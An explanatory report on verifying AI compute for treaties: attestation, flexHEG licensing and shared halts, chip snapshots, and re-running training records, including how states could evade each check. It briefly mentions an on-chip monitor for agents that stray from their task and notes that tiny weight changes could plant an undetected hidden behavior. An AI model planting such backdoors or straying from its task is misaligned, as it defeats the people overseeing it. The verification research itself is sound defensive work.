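With *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple released the source code of several components, including the one that builds and checks attestations, and offered rewards for finding flaws. These measures are unusually strong for a commercial service. But the security firm Trail of Bits cautioned in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. At the time, Apple made the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers.

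Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes extending the service beyond Apple's own hardware to Google's data centers, using Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip. According to Nvidia, the GPUs are from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple requires attestation that relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so that one dishonest or careless supplier could not defeat it alone. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

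According to Gloria Z, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company called Tinfoil have private AI services of a similar design in production. Google Cloud also rents confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs to other businesses. It quotes one customer, whose product handles sensitive work discussions, who needed signed proof that both the CPU and the GPU were running in a TEE. Attestation is therefore in commercial use, including for AI, as a way to keep customers' data from the operator.

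Gloria Z's strategy depends on this market. Governments might struggle to make AI companies install equipment that serves only inspectors. If the companies already want attestation to sell privacy, a verifier could add its own requirements to an existing system. TEEs are also much faster than the main cryptographic alternative, zero-knowledge proofs, which slow inference by several orders of magnitude when used to prove that an output came from a particular model.

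### What governance companies are building

Lucid Computing is trying to use these commercial parts to check compliance with rules. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that the company, incorporated in December 2024, has fifteen employees and raised $13 million in November 2026. One of its products gathers attestation reports into a record that customers can pass to others. Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* explains how a recipient can check the raw evidence without relying on Lucid, using the public root certificates of AMD, Intel and Nvidia. The recipient must still trust the chip makers.

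A more ambitious project puts verification equipment into a working research cluster. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version at a government-funded institute, using two servers with eight H100s each. It is meant to check claims about where the computing happens, how the operator uses it, and which model is loaded.

The design combines several sources of evidence. A separate module starts before the main computer, checks its firmware and signs readings of its power consumption, while the processors attest to their software and to the model. Other equipment limits and measures network traffic without keeping the contents. Another machine inside the cluster compares this evidence with a signed description of the job and issues a receipt. The receipt is meant to leave the building while the weights, training data and customer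 data stay inside.

Lucid builds and repairs the system, but the institute decides how to attack it, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. The two agreed beforehand to publish the results even if the system fails, which matters because a company that sells verification has an interest in reporting success. The project is due to take 18 months. Lucid says that sixteen GPUs are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has worked out how to scale the design to a hundred thousand chips, and that what it is building is "not a treaty-grade verification stack."

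Others are working on common formats for the evidence. In August 2026 the software company OPAQUE announced TRACE, an open format it developed with AMD, Intel and others. OPAQUE (2026) presents it as a way to give businesses evidence of compliance. With a shared format, a verifier would not have to write new software for every manufacturer's reports, but the reports would be no more accurate.

### What the measurement leaves out

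A report can be genuine and still mislead if the measurement omits something that affects how the program behaves. Suppose an approved program saves a copy of every conversation when a certain setting is on. If the measurement includes the program but not the setting, the report is the same whether the setting is on or off. Someone could exploit this omission without breaking any cryptography. Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such omissions when it audited WhatsApp's design, and Gloria Z thinks they are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail.

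The measurement also describes the machine only as it was at startup, and software can change afterwards. To address this, Tinfoil includes the configuration file in the initial measurement. A small program runs first, enforces the file's requirements and collects reports from the GPUs. Similarly, if the rules for arranging a model's numbers before hashing are too loose, two models that behave quite differently could have the same hash.

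Data can also leave the protected area legitimately. Gloria Z gives the example of a personal AI agent that runs in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, which runs elsewhere. The attestation is correct and Amazon can't see the prompts, but Anthropic receives them all. To confirm that nobody outside could read the prompts, a verifier would have to examine every service the program connects to.

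These are ordinary engineering problems that a careful team can fix one at a time, but the verifier has to keep fixing them. When someone discovers a flaw in a firmware version, every machine still running that version can no longer be trusted, even if it passed attestation the day before. Gloria Z expects some failures to come from neglect, such as software that isn't updated or checks that become a formality.

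### One approved program is not the whole chip

The way cloud companies share hardware creates a gap that matters much more for treaties. A program called a hypervisor can divide one machine into several virtual machines, each with its own protected area. An auditor may confirm that one virtual machine is running approved software while the hypervisor starts another with a different model or no monitoring. The two are isolated from each other, as customers want, so the first cannot report on the second.

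The commercial product does not show what else a machine is running. This hardly matters to a person worried about privacy, because their phone sends the conversation only to a server that has attested to its software, and an unapproved program on the same machine never receives it. But a treaty verifier needs to know about everything else the machine is doing.

Gloria Z illustrates the danger with a data center of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second. Suppose the declared work appears to occupy all of them, but the operator secretly diverts 1 percent of the computing power. That is the equivalent of 100 chips, or

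100 × 10^15 = 10^17 FLOP per second

The strict threshold in MIRI's treaty is 10^24 FLOP. A hidden run at 10^17 FLOP per second would reach it in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, if the chips ran at full speed without a pause. (Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls the calculation very rough.) At the more realistic 40 percent used earlier for a thousand H100s, the run would take about 290 days. That is still quick enough to worry a verifier, and in a data center ten times as large, 1 percent would be enough for such a run every month.

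So a verifier would have to measure computing very precisely. One acceptance target for Lucid's testbed is to estimate an H100's computation from its power consumption with an error of no more than 10 percent. If the estimates were consistently 10 percent too low across 10,000 chips, the operator could hide the work of 1,000 of them, again enough for such a run every month. Lucid intends to combine power readings with other evidence, so this is not the error margin of its whole system, but a good laboratory result could still fall far short of the precision a verifier needs.

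Chips could help by counting all the operations they perform, whichever program requests them. But detailed counts can reveal secrets about the protected work, so more complete accounting may reduce confidentiality. Other proposals involve estimating a facility's total work from outside the chips, for example from its network traffic.

One LessWrong commenter suggested a more drastic solution, making new cutting-edge GPUs run only approved software, much as iPhones run only apps that Apple has approved. The verifier would then not need to account for every operation. But whoever approved the software would decide what all those chips may do, and people who make the abuse claim worry about this kind of power.

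### Trusting whoever made the chip

Every attestation depends on trusting the manufacturer. Anyone who can issue certificates in its name, or who has a copy of a chip's key, can sign a report describing software that never ran, without possessing the chip. The verifier also has to take the manufacturer's word that the chip measures software correctly and keeps its memory private, because outsiders cannot inspect most of the design or see how the factory made the chip. Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of the technology to accept.

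How serious this is depends on who might cheat. A cloud company's customer mainly fears a dishonest or careless operator, and neither Nvidia nor Intel has much reason to ruin its reputation by helping one. But a government can pressure manufacturers in its own territory. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so China would have little reason to accept their certificates as proof of American compliance. The domestic check on surveillance has the same weakness, because Americans who used attestation to confirm that their government was not reading their conversations would depend on keys held by companies subject to that government. Apple's rule of two independent manufacturers does not remove the problem if the same government has power over both.

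Another difference is physical access, which researchers have used to defeat protections of this kind. According to Gloria Z, the designers of TEEs were originally concerned with software attacks, and data centers use cameras and locked cages to discourage physical ones. That is reasonable when the attacker is a rogue employee, but when the prover is a state, the state is the potential attacker and the guards work for it.

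Apple's response to the physical threat assumes that a skilled attacker may get hold of a server and overcome some of its protections. To make this difficult on a large scale, Apple photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, fits a switch that detects tampering, and checks the machine again on arrival at the data center while an outside observer monitors the process. To limit the harm from a small breach, it hides users' identities from the system that assigns requests to servers, so an attacker who has broken into one server cannot direct a particular person's requests to it.

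The first set of defenses could help under a treaty if the verifier's own people took the photographs and applied the seals. The second set would not help, because it works by keeping attackers from choosing their victims. A cheating state isn't looking for any particular person's data and could use whichever chips it had compromised.

Gloria Z thinks the security flaws are numerous but fixable with enough testing. Companies may not pay for all of that work, since they gain little from protecting a commercial service against a hostile state. She reports promising laboratory experiments with TEE-based verification that used a small model inside a main processor, and says the methods still need testing on frontier models in real data centers. Companies widely sell attestation for other purposes, but its use to check a state's compliance with a treaty is still only a proposed design.

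The most developed remedy is to publish the chip's design. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra produce open designs for security components, and manufacturers have put some open designs into commercial products, including Chromebook laptops. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes new governance hardware that would also be fully open source, so that all parties could audit it.

Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues therefore list scanning a finished chip to check its layout against the design as an unsolved research problem. A LessWrong commenter proposed a milder option, a law requiring manufacturers to show their designs to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. That might satisfy a domestic regulator, but a rival state would want to choose the experts.

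The keys need a separate solution. Several parties could each hold a key, so that no single company could forge a report. Or the chip's identity could come from a hardware fingerprint, like those Tee and Happel tested for location checks, so that the manufacturer would not have to create a secret key. Either change would require new chips, and Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips already in use may need replacing.

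*If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on LessWrong, says that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip both could trust in decades of arms-control talks, because each feared that the other's spies would hide something in it. To avoid the same problem in AI verification, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that does not require both sides to trust the same digital chip.

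## Hardware that can block or stop computation, and who controls it

The alternative is to design one device so openly that both sides can trust it. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose such a device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency. The odometer in Ammann and Dalrymple's essay for IFP is based on the same technology, but the study focuses much more on enforcement. With attestation, a verifier can learn that a chip has loaded a forbidden program. A flexHEG could also keep the program from running, so the abuse claim applies more strongly to it than to a location check or a signed report.

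### A processor that checks the chip beside it

A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a smaller guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. This would include data from any hidden job on the same chip, so the design should close the gap that virtual machines leave in commercial attestation. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest modifying the chip's network card for this purpose. Outside engineers might be able to do that without the chip maker's help.

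How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. To verify past work, it only has to show that somebody has opened it, because a secret cheat wants to avoid discovery. To enforce a limit on future work, it also has to defeat an owner who breaks it open without caring about discovery. If its sensors detected an intrusion, the enclosure would erase the chip's signing key and could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), listed nanothermite, an incendiary material, as a possible means of destruction. The designers would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

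### A training limit, step by step

Suppose two states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The guarantee processors would check this limit as follows.

1. Training starts from random weights, with a count of zero.
2. Whenever a chip computes something, such as an adjustment to the weights, its guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt stating how many FLOP went into the result.
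3. The next chip to use that result adds its own work to the count and issues a new receipt.
4. At the end, the processors combine the receipts into a total for the finished weights.
5. The owner sends the verifier a signed statement that the total is below the limit.

If chips A, B and C contributed x, y and z FLOP, the total is

F = x + y + z

and the only thing that has to leave the enclosure is the claim that F < L, where L is the limit. A company that used 7 × 10^25 FLOP would disclose that it had used less than 10^26. Its exact total, training data and model design would stay secret.

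The computation in a real training run is harder to add up. Suppose 5 × 10^25 FLOP have already gone into a model, and two chips each calculate a small update from the same weights. Both receipts include the whole history, so adding them counts that work twice and gives about 10^26 FLOP, which puts a lawful run at the limit when it is only halfway there. The receipts therefore have to record both how much computation was done and where it came from.

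An owner might also hide earlier computation by disguising its output as ordinary training data. The designers think this is probably solvable. They are less confident about a developer who trains several specialized models, each within the limit, and combines them into one system. The chips could not easily detect that the models belonged together. Such a system should be weaker than a single model trained with the same total computation, so the designers would set the limit lower to compensate.

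The same count could enforce the limit. Before each operation, the guarantee processor would add that operation's computation to the running total and block the operation if the sum exceeded L. No report would have to leave the building. When chips only verify, some information has to leave, and governments must decide how to respond to violations. Enforcement on the chip can avoid both and so reveal less about an owner's work, but it gives whoever writes the rules direct control over the computing.

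### Licenses that expire

Offline licensing is much simpler. An authority signs a license that names a chip and an expiry date. The chip checks the signature, compares the date with an internal clock that the owner cannot turn back, and runs until the license expires. The chip needs no connection to the authority, because the owner can fetch the license and load it by hand.

The flexHEG designers argue that an expiring license is the only reliable off switch. A chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block a command to stop. Blocking a new license would not keep the chip running, because the chip stops when its old license expires. The authority can therefore halt chips by not signing new licenses.

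How quickly the chips halt depends on how long their licenses last. At 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. With three-month licenses, they could perform another 3 × 10^26 FLOP after the authority stopped signing, three times the limit in the example. With ten-minute licenses, they could perform only 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fortieth of the strict threshold in MIRI's treaty. But very short licenses would make every data center depend on constant renewals, and a cyberattack on the licensing office could stop lawful work everywhere.

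Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might add a simple form of licensing to existing chips. The manufacturer or a regulator would periodically authorize each chip after auditors received evidence that its work complied with the rules. This would be quick to deploy but would rely on the chips' present security, which does not fully withstand physical attack. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing offline licensing alongside flexHEG, partly to reduce near-term risk.

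### A halt that either rival can trigger

If several governments hold licensing keys, the number of signatures a license needs determines who can stop the chips. Suppose n governments hold keys and a license needs k signatures. The number of governments that must refuse to sign in order to cause a halt is

h = n − k + 1

If two governments must both sign, h is 1, and either could stop all the chips in both countries by refusing to renew. If one signature is enough, h is 2, and the chips stop only when both refuse.

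If either state can trigger a halt, a state that fears its rival is about to lose control of a dangerous system doesn't have to persuade the rival to stop. (A proposal called Plan A includes a shared halt.) But each state could also use the halt to threaten the other's economy during a trade dispute. Carrying out the threat would stop the threatening state's own chips too, unless the licenses were specific to each chip and it withheld only its rival's.

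In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest the opposite rule to protect against abuse. A license from any one of several major states would keep chips running, so all of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips could be disabled. But a government could then license its own violations. Two rivals could avoid this problem only by requiring both signatures, which would let each halt the other's chips. Five governments could require three signatures, so that a halt would also take three refusals, but this helps only if the five do not vote as two blocs.

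Licenses could also help with chips that fail to answer location checks. Aarne and Petrie worry that a government might hide chips and claim to have lost them. If the government could show that nobody had licensed the missing chips, its rivals would know the chips were idle, wherever they were. But it is technically harder to prove that no license exists than to show one that does.

### Who writes the rules

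Control of a flexHEG's rules could rest with anyone from the chip's owner alone to a large group of states that must all sign each update. The designers acknowledge that a worldwide regime for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse." Such a regime could censor or disable lawful work. If a rule could let a model run only with a safety filter, another could require a political filter. Licenses for individual chips are more dangerous, because a government could refuse them to an opposition newspaper and grant them to everyone else.

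Dalrymple (2025) suggested how far such control might reach in *flexHEG*, a talk to AI safety researchers. He imagined tradable permits for running advanced AI agents, similar to taxi medallions, with only 50,000 in the world. Whoever set that number would decide how large a worldwide industry could become.

In the same talk he set out requirements meant to limit this power. He divides security into confidentiality (nobody else can read the owner's data), integrity (nobody else can alter it) and availability (nobody can stop the owner from computing). The owner would keep control of confidentiality and integrity, and the authority would have power only over availability. It could use that power only through published policies, with no "secret lever" for shutting down a particular customer. A quorum would approve policy changes and could also change its own membership, so a system started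 by one country could later be controlled by many. He wants updates to be possible as often as every ten minutes in an emergency.

Dalrymple also requires that the device work in a building where data can enter but physically cannot leave. Rules would arrive by broadcast, like the satellite signals in a receive-only location check. This protects strongly against covert surveillance, because a firmware change cannot add an outgoing cable. The design suits a closed training site under enforced rules, but not a data center that serves customers over the internet or proves its compliance by sending signed claims, since both need an outgoing connection.

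The division between data and availability is also weaker than it looks. An authority could issue a rule that stops the chip unless the owner hands over its records. The device itself would leak nothing, but the owner would have to choose between disclosing the records and losing the use of the data center. Dalrymple's original concept would have prevented this by allowing permanent limits on future rules. Two months after his talk, he and his colleagues wrote in the ARIA study that such limits are most likely infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define a term like "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to apply, and then write firmware that would never need to be corrected. They added that the people in charge might not choose to limit their own power.

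In the 2024 memo, the designers hoped to remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspections. But by 2025 they had concluded that a chip cannot detect malicious intent and that nobody could justify complete trust in an enclosure that had never been widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need to know where the devices are and who owns them.

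Their best protection for lawful users is a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. It lists a few things a chip may always do, even after its license expires. The chip could run in a small cluster with little outside bandwidth, or run a model that an authority had already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model even if every government refused to renew its licenses. But because nobody could revoke these permissions, nobody could correct mistakes in them either, and an approved model would remain approved even if it turned out to be dangerous.

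Aarne and Petrie would also limit any agreement to genuine threats to international security and write protections into national laws or even constitutions. They would put enforcement only on specialized AI chips, never on personal communication devices, and think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. Several states would have to consent to changes to the rules. This requirement should protect China and the United States from each other, but it protects their citizens less if both governments want the same kind of control over them.

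Two versions of the technology would not need a single party to write the rules for everyone's chips. In the first, which the designers call a binding commitment, owners set a limit on their own chips for a fixed time and cannot remove it early. Two states could each promise not to do a larger training run for six months, check that the other had made the same promise, and renew before it lapsed. In the second, the chips only verify computation and do not block it. Aarne and Petrie argue that this would give governments no new power to restrict anyone, because owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. A government might still punish them for refusing, but it would have to do so openly and through its existing powers.

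Aarne and Petrie also think that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules. They fear that a state might find a flaw, free its own chips and then withhold its signature from any change that would release its rivals'. With verification alone, the rivals could respond at once. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race 1.5. Suppose the side that defects first has a 75 percent chance of winning if no catastrophe happens, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, defection is worth

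0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is almost exactly what the agreement is worth. If a quick response cut the chance of winning to 60 percent, the figure would fall to 0.81 and defection would no longer pay. The values are only illustrative, and a state that badly wanted to win would reach a different answer.

### Beijing's suspicions and Nvidia's refusal

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips. It asked for documents about possible backdoors, according to tportal's *Nvidia odbacila kineske optužbe o 'kill switchu' u AI čipovima*, which cites the New York Times.

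In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the accusation and also argued against building such controls at all. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* read the statement as a message to the American lawmakers behind the Chip Security Act.

Reber argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a vulnerability no matter who controls it, because hackers and hostile states will try to take it over. Good security uses several layers of defense so that no single failure can shut down a system, and a kill switch would create a single point of failure. The consequences could be serious, since medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars use Nvidia's processors. Governments and industry worked together to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers discovered them in computer processors, and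 Reber thought it would be perverse for governments now to order new flaws.

Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip of 1993, a US National Security Agency project that offered strong encryption but let the government read the messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the mere existence of government access made people distrust the technology. Reber predicted the same loss of trust in American products. He rejected the comparison with features that let owners find or erase a lost phone, because users control those features and can choose not to use them. A hardwired kill switch, he wrote, would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He preferred open monitoring software that customers run with their knowledge and consent.

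Nvidia's argument deserves an answer on its merits, although the company had a commercial reason to make it. The H20 chip was earning Nvidia billions of dollars a quarter, and tportal reports that export restrictions had cut the company's revenue by about $8 billion.

Much of Reber's case is against secret access, which the flexHEG designers also reject. Dalrymple would leave data under its owner's control, unlike the Clipper Chip, which let the government read private messages. The system would not cover medical scanners or cars if governments applied it only to specialized AI chips. Someone who stole a licensing key could use it to keep forbidden chips running, but not to stop anyone else's.

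Stolen keys for firmware updates would be far more dangerous, because a thief could write new rules. Requiring signatures from several governments would reduce that risk. Chip makers already have similar power, since many chips run only firmware the manufacturer has signed, but owners can usually decline an update. FlexHEG could remove that choice by blocking any chip with outdated firmware.

The comparison to a parking brake that someone else controls is a much harder objection to answer, because it accurately describes an operating license. Publishing the design would tell customers that someone else can stop their hardware remotely, but it wouldn't give them that control. The designers can promise shared control and a baseline of permitted work, and they can argue that governments frightened of AI will impose some form of oversight anyway. Whether this justifies the license depends mostly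 on how dangerous one thinks AI is. The designers concede this, since their whole proposal assumes that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology.

Nvidia has since changed its position. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes the company's optional location software as open source and unable to disable a processor. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* reports that on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require specialist cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS and covers more than 100,000 data-center processors. This is still far from a kill switch, but these customers must now consent to monitoring to do business with Nvidia.

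Beijing's suspicion is harder to settle, because a company cannot easily prove that a closed design contains no hidden function. In the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) notes that there is no widely documented case of a major American chip maker admitting that it remotely disabled chips over an export violation. This is weak reassurance, because anyone with that power would want to save it for a crisis.

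The flexHEG designers would reply that Chinese engineers could inspect the design and both sides could monitor the supply chain. If that were not enough, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and locking it whenever their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly run forbidden work. But either bloc could make its processor produce errors to lock the device, so each would still depend on the other's good behavior to keep its chips running.

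Timing makes this worse, because the ARIA study's hypothetical path to flexHEG begins with customer demand for better security and with American export controls, and reaches international control only later. In the early years, a Chinese buyer could receive a chip governed by rules written in Washington, which is what the regulator accused Nvidia of selling. The designers admit that the first international version would not be entirely trustworthy, because no outsiders would have watched the chips being made.

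### How close the hardware is

The 2024 memo said that a concentrated effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. No team appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete flexHEG by December 2026, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the devices "conceptual". Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a variant that places an open-source checking chip beneath the AI chip's memory, where it would observe everything passing in and out. Some components, including secure processors and confidential computing, are already in commercial use. The complete device and the shared halt exist only as designs. Licensing AI chips under a treaty is also only a design, although Sharma writes that the semiconductor industry typically disables chips remotely through software, firmware or licensing controls.

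There is commercial demand for hardware that can intervene in computation under the customer's control. *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Sentry, an on-chip security layer that monitors AI agents and can "intervene instantly" if one strays from its task. More than 100 companies were using the wider platform when it launched that September. These companies have an obvious reason to restrain their own agents, but much less reason to pay for equipment that lets a foreign government restrain them. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple doubt that the industry will develop hardware for governance on its own, or in time for the data centers now being built, so they want public money for it.

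Petrie and Aarne hoped to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which was ambitious by their own estimates. Adding it to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, the whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Equipment fitted to existing chips could be ready sooner, but it would be easier for an attacker to detach.

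## Proving how a model was trained or run without showing it

A flexHEG needs hardware that nobody has finished building. Other methods get most of their evidence from the computation itself, because training produces a long series of intermediate results that is hard to fake. A verifier can repeat a small part of the work and compare the results. Or the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof, so nobody has to repeat the work.

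### Fingerprints on the chip, a record at the data center

While at Harvard, Yonadav Shavit designed an early scheme to let governments check how much computation and what data went into a large model without reading the developer's files. He described it in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the firmware keeps a hash of it where the owner cannot alter it.
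2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which is a record of the training data in order, the settings, the random seeds and a series of checkpoints (complete copies of the weights, saved at intervals). The verifier receives only a hash of this record.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
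4. For every stored hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides test the transcript on a small computer cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection.

The copies have to come at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy contains only a fragment of it. But even a fragment contains millions of numbers that depend on everything earlier in the run. Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could find a different, legitimate run ending in the same fragment. He did not prove this, and he left reliable testing of transcripts to later research.

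Inspectors do not need to see every chip. If a fraction f of the chips hold evidence of cheating and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

because (1 − f)^n is the chance that all n checks miss. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly performs 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. Even at full speed, it would need about 3,900 chips. About 95 percent of those would store at least one hash during the month, so f is about 3.7 percent, and checking 62 chips gives a 90 percent chance of finding evidence. Shavit's full formula, which allows for longer runs, gives about 770 inspections a year for this company.

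Smaller runs are harder to catch because they leave traces on fewer chips. At 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in MIRI's treaty, the same company would need about 7,600 inspections a year. For the whole world, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching runs of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. By the same arithmetic, runs of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300. These figures also apply only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a copy made before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

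The spread claim therefore applies to this scheme too. Shavit excluded personal computers because enforcing rules there would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers," which he considered ethically unacceptable. He accepted, as Baker and colleagues later did, that smaller runs would escape verification.

Shavit's scheme also has a gap inside the data center. AI chips do other work, such as climate modeling, and the firmware cannot easily distinguish that work from training. Until someone solves this problem, Shavit would exempt a fraction of each owner's chips from monitoring. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the owner lets the verifier monitor, and a developer who wanted to cheat would use the others.

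### Re-running part of the record

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, introduced the method of testing a training record by repeating parts of the training. Jia's team wanted to let a developer prove that it had trained a model it claimed to own. The developer saves checkpoints of the weights at intervals and logs the data used at each stage and the settings. The verifier chooses pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Researchers later forged records that passed early versions of the test.

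Forging a training record is easier for a state hiding a treaty violation than for the forger in an ownership dispute, who is typically a thief without the real record who wants to spend less than the training cost. The state can work from the real record, and it may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the original run.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to block the known forgeries, first by limiting the developer's choices. Their protocol uses a hash of the whole dataset, combined with a small random number, to set both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data changes both unpredictably. A forger therefore cannot pick convenient starting weights, or arrange the data so that training leads to weights chosen in advance.

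To test a segment of the record, the verifier starts from checkpoint W₀, trains on the declared data and obtains weights V. If the developer declared that the segment ended at W₁, the error is

e = 2‖V − W₁‖ / (‖V − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

where the double bars measure the distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the gap between the two results by the average distance that the weights moved. An honest segment gives a small e, and the verifier rejects anything above an agreed tolerance.

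The sampling formula works for segments as well as chips. If 1 percent of the segments are false and the verifier re-runs 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance falls to 26 percent. The segments also have to be short. Re-running 300 of them takes 1 percent of the original computation only if the record has 30,000, and each one needs a stored copy of the weights, which may take terabytes for a large model. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could save few checkpoints at first, then retrain whichever segment the verifier picks and save checkpoints more often, so that the verifier repeats only a small part of it.

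A verifier can also apply a test that takes little compute to every segment. A language model briefly memorizes the text it has just trained on, so it predicts that text better than comparable text it has never seen. This advantage is usually largest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text, and it fades later. A made-up checkpoint lacks this pattern. By checking 1 percent of the data in each segment, the verifier can run the new tests with about 1.3 percent of the compute used for training, plus the compute needed to re-run any segments that look suspicious.

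The experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) with 18 checkpoints. Choi and colleagues then simulated several ways of cheating:

- They joined the records of two different runs. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the model's memory of earlier text vanished.
- They invented checkpoints by averaging real ones. The model's overall accuracy looked normal, but the memory pattern was missing.
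- They secretly added data to one segment. The memory test missed this, because the verifier cannot test for text it has never seen. But adding even 5 percent of computer code moved the weights further than usual, and re-running the segment exposed it.
- They left out some of the declared data. The memory test detected this even when they omitted only 5 percent.

These are good results for a small model. By the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, the run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/150,000 of MIRI's strict threshold. The memory pattern was clearer in published models with up to a billion weights, which is encouraging. But the paper calls its tests heuristics and acknowledges that a modest amount of hidden data in a few segments would pass. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of how companies train their best models. In reinforcement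 learning, a model produces much of its own training data during training, so nobody can fix the data in advance.

Baker and colleagues worry that a developer could falsify its code as well as its data. It could submit a "training" program that only copies finished weights out of a file. Or it could pad the declared program with useless operations that its chips never performed, to account for time they spent on something else. Baker and colleagues list many further checks, such as whether the model improved at the rate expected from its size and data, but they say it is unclear which combination would be enough.

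In the GPT-2 experiments, the verifier saw all the data, code and weights. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster that would let the verifier learn only whether the tests passed. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, while the developer would control the building and limit what information leaves it. This would answer most of the objection that verification exposes secrets, but the verifier would need hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run, and the experiments did not include such a cluster.

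Re-running can also affect ordinary users' privacy. To check how a company uses a finished model, a verifier could regenerate a random sample of the model's answers, but someone would have to keep users' prompts until then. Baker and colleagues recognize this confidentiality problem and suggest safeguards, though the company would still be storing private conversations for verification.

### Why honest runs disagree

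Two honest runs of the same program can end with slightly different weights. Computers round each sum to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different types of GPU split up long sums differently, and even a single GPU may not always add in the same order. The resulting differences grow over thousands of training steps.

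Choi and colleagues allow for this with their tolerance, but it also leaves room for cheating. They admit that very small changes to the weights, perhaps enough to plant a hidden behavior, could go unnoticed.

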